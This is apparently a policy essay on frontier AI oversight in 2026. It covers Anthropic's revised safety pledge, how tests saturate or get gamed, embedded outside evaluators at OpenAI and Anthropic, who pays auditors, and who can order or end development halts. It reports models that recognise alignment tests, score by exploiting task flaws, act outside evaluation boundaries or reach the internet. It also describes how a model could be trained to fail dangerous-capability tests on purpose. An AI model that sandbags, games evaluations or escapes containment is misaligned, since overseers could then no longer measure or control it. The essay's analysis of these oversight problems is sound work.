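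Anthropic dropped that general pledge on 24 February 2026. It now lists separately what it will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry list if its rivals don't. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies if even one serious rival is careless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* describes the change as a refusal to stop if a competitor has already released a comparable or better model.

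Anthropic's first reason is that if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected, and it thinks the US government has put competitiveness ahead of safety. Some of the protections it had planned for later models may be impossible for one company to provide alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

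These reasons deserve weight, and Anthropic revised the policy openly when it could have kept the pledge and quietly defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet. But even good reasons for withdrawing the pledge do little to help anyone who had relied on it. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

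A related clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Those conditions limit the damage, but if every developer has such a clause, each can lower its safeguards part of the way toward those of the least careful developer.

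Companies can also tighten their own standards. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's shares, which rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have moved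 the price.

The delay suggests that competition does not always lower standards. It also shows how much depends on the people in charge. Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress, and it could have decided in November not to wait. Amodei himself asks for laws that would block models that reach certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

### Why the test needs an independent owner

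A test saturates when models score so highly that it no longer tells them apart. This has happened to Anthropic in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing a test of knowledge does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A less careful developer could use the same uncertainty to justify doing nothing, and it would gain little by paying for a harder test that might delay its own product.

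Mistakes in a test can also hide a danger. If the marking key is wrong on 8 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 92 and stays below a threshold of 95.

Developers can also fit a model to a test they know. When the test measures dangerous abilities, they may be tempted to make the model score badly. A developer could train its model to fail the familiar questions while keeping the underlying knowledge, or train its filters on the exact attacks that the tester will use. Developers may do this unintentionally, since engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. An independent owner of the test can keep some questions secret, replace them when they leak and retire the test when it no longer measures anything.

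Even a developer acting in good faith can test its models less rigorously than it should. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities to be low, which may be right, but it was assessing the effect of its own mistake.

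A dispute about measurement may now be forming around Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under the July policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company finds that AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. The baseline is the fastest pace the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase.

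In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the acceleration. This resembles the second route across the threshold, but the measures differ. METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities overall, so the figure may overstate the change. On the other hand, AI may already have been helping a year earlier, so the increase could be larger when measured against a time before such help. Anthropic's policy lets Anthropic decide which comparison counts. That decision can affect whether a model is considered highly capable, which triggers the promises to delay and, if the company has removed important details from the public risk report, an outside review.

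Outsiders have already improved this threshold once. Readers noticed that the February wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity, which are very different, and Anthropic clarified it in April.

An independent owner of a safety test knows less about each model than the developer does, and if the test is secret, nobody outside can find its errors. The owner could let a small outside panel inspect the questions in use, and could publish each set after retiring it. Developers should be able to challenge a faulty question, but not remove it themselves.

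### A common minimum or a single rule

A common minimum sets the least every developer must do and lets any of them do more, while a single binding rule sets the same requirement for everyone. The choice between them differs for measurement and safeguards.

A single rule is better for measurement. If one developer gives volunteers a week with its model and another gives them an hour, nobody can compare the results. Incident reports and the definition of a successful attack should also be standard. Developers can run extra tests, but they should all run the common test in the same way.

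For safeguards, a minimum usually makes more sense. It addresses the problem behind Anthropic's February revision, because competition from the least careful developer can no longer push safeguards below a certain level. Developers can still try something better. A well-known drawback is that the minimum may become the most that anyone does. A developer that has met its legal duty has less reason to spend money on further safeguards, especially if the work would delay a release.

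The shared body could raise the minimum standard over time. Anthropic has already made a voluntary commitment of this kind. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. A shared body could make the safeguard compulsory for all developers after, say, six months. Some developers might then hide improvements to avoid new obligations, so the body would need to reward those that share them, perhaps by giving them longer to comply.

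A minimum standard also doesn't prevent developers from being too strict. A filter that refuses every question about viruses makes a biological attack harder, but it also blocks vaccine researchers. If developers strike this balance differently, both researchers and attackers can choose the most permissive model. There may be a case for a single rule on who gets access to the most dangerous material and what proof of identity they must give.

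More than one body may set these rules. They could be national regulators, an industry standards body of the kind Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, or competing licensed verifiers. Suppose three bodies use the same test, in which a model tries 200 times to break into a network, but one allows two break-ins, another five and the third ten. A model that broke in five times would pass with two of them. If the bodies also depend on developers for fees or members, the strictest one will lose business until it relaxes its limit. Overlapping standards can also leave companies unsure which to follow, as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained.

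Competition can improve safety standards when the people who choose a standard also suffer if it is a bad one. An insurer that pays for break-ins, for example, has a reason to prefer the test that best predicts them. Brundage wants some demands on developers to differ, so that there is both a minimum and pressure to exceed it. This works only if no standard-setter can go below the minimum. Rival standard-setters can then compete to find dangers that the common test misses, and a developer gains nothing by looking for the most lenient limit on risk.

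## Who verifies compliance

A developer that says it meets a safety standard may be making several claims. It might claim that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, that its filters would stop an attacker, that training did not reward the model for deceiving people, or that staff waited the promised 14 days before using a new model in research. An outsider can test the weapons claim by giving the model tasks, but needs company logs and conversations with staff to check the 14-day wait. Verification therefore depends heavily on access, and developers still grant most of that access on their own terms.

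### What access makes visible

A tester with an ordinary customer's access can send requests and read the answers. This exposes few of the developer's secrets, but filters may hide what the model can do. Outside evaluators usually negotiate for more access. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

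Even when evaluators have good access to a model, its failure at a task proves little. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the test gave only a lower bound, and an attacker who let the model process more text might get further.

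Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then excluded the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might block its release, to see whether it would do badly on purpose. The model answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of cases, and in none of the comparison cases. A tester who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

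Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results beyond the settings tested. Reviewers therefore have reason to examine many transcripts of a model's real work as well. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a model concealing something, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none of these cases. Reading 3,000 lowers that chance to about 5%. The calculation doesn't hold if the developer picks the transcripts.

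| Verifier | Access needed | Can establish | Cannot establish | How secrets stay protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Everything, which they already have | Faults at any stage, including early training | Anything that outsiders would have to take on trust | Information stays inside the company |
| Rival developer | The model, with some safeguards relaxed | Faults that the builder's own tests miss | Whether the builder follows its own procedures | The rival sees answers but not training methods |
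| Hired auditor | Documents, logs and staff | Whether practice matches the safety framework | That the wish to keep a client did not soften the report | Contract with the developer |
| Assigned auditor | Documents, logs and staff | Whether practice matches the safety framework, with less pressure to please | Dangers that the standard leaves out | Contract, plus rules set by whoever assigns the auditor |
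| Government tester | Models before release and, for compliance, internal records | Dangers that only people with classified knowledge would recognise | Problems at stages it does not see | Secrecy laws and exemptions from public-records requests |
| Embedded evaluator | Continuing access to checkpoints, records and staff | How a problem arose and whether the company noticed | Anything outside the agreed scope | Company devices, escorts and redactions |

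Outside testing carries some danger. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its external testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Testers often lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so whoever approves a verifier should check that the verifier can contain the model.

### Self-assessment and checks by rivals

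Self-assessment is the best way to find faults early, because the developer's staff can look at any checkpoint without negotiating access. It is weaker as evidence for outsiders, and its value depends on whether staff feel free to report bad news. During the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, outside checks suffer too, because employees often know which records an evaluator should ask for.

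Rival developers have the skills to check each other's models and a commercial reason to be thorough. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that the tests would work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well at resisting attempts to talk them out of their trained safeguards.

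The exercise protected secrets well because neither company had to show the other how it trained its models. For the same reason, neither could tell whether the other followed its own safety framework. The results also came late. GPT-5 was not available for testing, and both companies had released newer models by the time they published.

Elon Musk wants to extend such checks to unreleased models from the main American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", according to Rubio-Licht. Testing before release would make the results more useful, but it would also show each company what its competitors are about to sell. Companies that test one another repeatedly might also go easy on each other to avoid harsh reports in return. Checks by rivals seem more useful for giving a neutral verifier leads than for deciding who has complied.

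### Government testers and the lesson of Boeing

Government testing before release began in the United States with voluntary agreements. Under the agreements described in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the two companies gave the federal institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it had later given the American institute early versions of its o3 model to test for cyber and biological capabilities.

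A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for fees, and it can use classified knowledge of weapons that no private auditor would have. But American developers can still decline to take part, whereas the European Commission can demand access. The federal centre's small budget also limits how much it can test.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as regularly blocking model releases based on unspecified criteria. Unless officials publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model met a safety standard or merely satisfied the officials.

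ARI would have government examiners check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises ten tests and runs all ten has complied, but ten may be too few. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself because that judgment shapes the next set of standards. Examiners would test models and inspect company practices, so they could find out if a model has crossed a capability threshold without any response from the developer, or if the developer never ran the test.

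Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in June for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, and for a government agency able to block dangerous models. According to The Decoder, he offered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as a model. But the FAA cannot check every part of every design itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work. Boeing paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

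In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he described the outcome as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who took part reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

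The FAA delegated the checks to people who understood the aircraft. But those people depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA knew too little about the design to notice what they left out. To address that lack of knowledge, ARI's blueprint would have the government permanently carry out some examinations in every area of risk, so that its staff keep the skill to repeat a private verifier's work and spot a bad report.

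### The embedded-evaluator pledges of September 2026

Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, and committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Rubio-Licht quotes him as saying that such teams should be able to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", so they would examine the company's conduct as well as its models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes him as saying that they should also have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

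Hard bargaining soon began over the right to publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

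Both companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Some caution is reasonable, because a training method can be very valuable to a rival. But the same method may also explain why a model deceives its users, so redacting it can remove evidence of a risk.

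Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's later agreement with METR, which grants employee-level access and gives the company no veto over findings, comes closest to what Amodei promised.

OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November. In one, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed for assessing alignment.

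Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

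Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests under terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw chains of thought. Transluce says this isn't "employee-level" access. Its staff can ask for more, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but an unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

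Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may improve safety, but it is closer to consulting than verification.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had described. thezvi considers this gap more important than the pilots' length. Even if the pilots produced excellent research on models, outsiders could still be unable to tell whether OpenAI complies with its framework.

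Restrictions on talking to staff matter for the same reason. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in the report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She added that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what had been left out.

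OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company links the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord. The pilots may well satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator and does not specify how reviews should work.

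By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that the evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Nightingale's prediction that Apollo will probably have to say it could not reach a conclusion. Because of disputes like this, someone other than the developer should make the final decision on access.

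### Access after the Hugging Face break-in

After the July break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to review it, though it had no legal duty to choose them or let them publish. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

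A team of three could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate case.

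METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, after OpenAI had redacted non-public information. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

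This acknowledgement deserves more attention than the redactions. An evaluator who needs an invitation has to consider whether the developer will invite them back. A public investigator with a legal right of entry could demand every transcript on the first day without that concern.

During roughly the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from that summary. It is sensible to keep details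 of a security system confidential, but readers should at least be told that something was redacted.

### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic pays for Faculty's work. It already had a commercial relationship with Faculty's parent, Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the same developer. Faculty may do careful work, but a critical report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation contract is worth.

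Refusing the developer's money removes only part of this pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and desks, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to give them more access. The two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The nonprofits also need money for salaries, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC that evaluation still lacks a viable business model.

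The best evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. State law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers left about half of the plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured a random sample of the same sites to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

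Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks indicated that the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants.

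The researchers tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of a model. But back-checks would suit the parts of AI verification that produce a definite result. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same saved checkpoint. If the auditor had falsified ten results, the team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those tests.

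Random assignment is harder to copy, because only a handful of organisations can do this work. If three are qualified and two have business with the developer, only one is left to assign. Rotation also makes it harder to protect secrets, since an auditor who moves from one developer to its rival takes knowledge along. A shared body would probably have to build a larger pool of auditors and enforce cooling-off periods before assignment could work as it did in Gujarat.

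*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, applies the payment objection to independent verification organisations. These are the licensed private assessors that several recent American bills and laws rely on. Developers would typically choose and pay these assessors, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. The essay acknowledges that supporters such as the scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do, that competition keeps their methods current, and that the government can hold them to account through their licences. But licensing helps only if the government can recognise a bad audit, which the FAA failed to do at Boeing.

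ARI would keep private verifiers but change their incentives. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer and require verifiers to rotate. In the final phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their reports would prompt a review. This arrangement resembles the Gujarat reform, except that the developer would still choose one of the verifiers. Passing a check would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

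The essay prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money behind its assessment of risk. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer covering that damage should expect to pay out an average of $20 million a year. If it accepts a flattering estimate of 0.5% and charges $5 million a year, it loses an average of $15 million a year. An auditor who signs the same estimate keeps the fee and usually loses nothing until something goes wrong.

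Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. An insurer with $10 billion in capital goes bankrupt whether the damage is $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers also have little history of AI accidents to base prices on, and developers could shop around for the least demanding insurer. Insurers would still need access to training records, because without it they would be pricing the risk largely on the developer's word. Insurance seems most useful for damage that is large but payable, such as a break-in at another company. Risks that could exceed any insurer's capital still need a verifier whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

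## Who can order a halt, and who can end it

During 2026 the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic each ordered halts. The halts covered different activities, were based on very different evidence and lasted from 11 days to six weeks or more. In every case, whoever ordered the halt also decided when to end it.

### What a halt stops, and what starts it

A halt on training interrupts the run that is changing the model. The developer keeps the last checkpoint and can continue from it later, so the main losses are time and the cost of idle chips. Staff can still use existing models, so a training halt alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. A halt on internal use stops staff from running those models. After the break-in, OpenAI paused inference (running a trained model) in its research clusters for runs that could execute code.

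A halt on release only keeps a model from customers. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Withdrawing a model already on the market is harder because customers have built on it, and TechCentral points out that no authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

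Either a preset threshold or a person's judgment can trigger a halt. With a threshold, everyone knows beforehand which test result will lead to a halt, so the developer can dispute the measurement but not the halt that follows from it. But thresholds cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. In September an OpenAI research model reached the internet through a configuration error, which a test of the model's abilities might never have revealed. A person using judgment can respond to such surprises, but can also stop work for reasons that nobody else can check.

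A halt may last for a fixed period, until the developer meets a condition, or until whoever ordered it lifts it. The power to end a halt is separate from the power to order one. If the developer can end a halt that an official ordered, it may resume work within hours. If the official can refuse to lift the order without giving reasons, a two-week halt can turn into a ban.

The two decisions also need different evidence, since a sign of danger may justify stopping, but restarting requires some assurance that the danger has gone. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper, Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for a restart stricter than the test that led to the halt. A stricter test makes it less likely that an unrepaired model will pass by luck. Suppose a model passes if it breaks into a replica network no more than twice in 200 attempts. It succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average,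 and it fails the test by breaking in three times. If the developer repairs nothing and reruns the test, the model has a 68% chance of passing. With three retests, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once. If a restart instead requires 200 attempts with no break-ins, the chance of passing a single retest falls to 13%.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett wanted to know what all developers should do when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

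1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models, because a capability that has appeared in one model may well appear in others like it.
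4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold.

The paper doesn't specify how similar two models have to be or how much danger is too much. It describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who checks that developers comply and who permits the restart.

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results before release, and outsiders press them to pause if the results are alarming. Employees may blow the whistle, but nobody enforces anything, and each developer decides for itself when to resume. Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version. Events in 2026 gave this one slight support, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused valuable work without a legal order. But neither pause obliged rivals to stop, so the third step was missing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence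 Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

The agreed version replaces public pressure with a contract. Each developer promises to have a third party test its models, to tell the others about any failure, and to pause when any developer's model fails. The developers monitor one another and decide together when to resume, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. A rich developer might pay the contractual penalty instead of pausing, and competition law may forbid rivals from making such an agreement.

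On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House accord that followed is the closest thing to a written agreement, but the milestones reported by CNA do not require a signatory to pause when another's model fails a test.

A common auditor is one organisation that runs the same tests at every participating developer. It tells all of them when any model fails, and none may resume without its permission. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best compromise between what society needs and what developers might accept. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR has since obtained access inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it cannot order either to stop. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at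 two developers at once, which would rule out a common auditor.

Several auditors could share the work, as long as a failure found by any of them starts a pause everywhere. The accord's requirement that each company hire its own auditor could grow into such an arrangement. But the auditors may find it hard to agree on a danger threshold, and a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

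In the version required by law, developers must commission outside tests, and must pause and notify a regulator when a model fails. The regulator alerts other developers, supervises the auditor's investigation and can impose fines. It also decides when work may resume, on the auditor's recommendation. This is the only version in which a democratically accountable institution takes part in the decision. Passing the law takes time, though, and a government friendly to the industry may not enforce it.

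The European Commission's powers come closest, but a failed test does not automatically trigger them. Alaga and Schuett also foresaw that regulators might use existing powers for a purpose they were not intended for, as Washington did in June.

### The halts of 2026

| Who ordered it | What stopped | Evidence | Length | Who ended it | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; in practice, everyone's | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | 18 days | The same department | Anthropic, by negotiating with the department |
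| OpenAI, July and August | Some internal use; training of models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in; early signs of a dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | Two weeks for the training | OpenAI | No outsider had a formal route |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | OpenAI | No outsider had a formal route |
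| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | The company's view that its security and alignment needed to improve | At least six weeks | Anthropic will decide in January | No outsider has a formal route |

The June order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under these controls, giving a foreigner access to restricted technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. It reached the company at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

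Cybersecurity News (2026) traces the government's concern to Amazon executives and to reviewers at the National Security Agency, who thought users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials described only one narrow technique, verbally. The technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. TechCentral reports that in one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw, so the finding may have been more serious than Anthropic's account suggests.

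Without a published threshold, neither side could settle the argument by pointing to a test result. Anthropic's executives negotiated with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department had issued the order. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people cited in Fortune (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Other developers cannot use that promise as a standard to meet in advance.

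The government showed that it could stop a model within hours, which is useful in an emergency. Its process over the next 18 days was weaker, because one department made the accusation, heard the defence and gave the verdict. Anthropic later said the negotiation had no rules or protocol. According to TechCentral, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. Officials intervened again that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Axios reports. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It has also drafted a bill that would allow courts to order halts.

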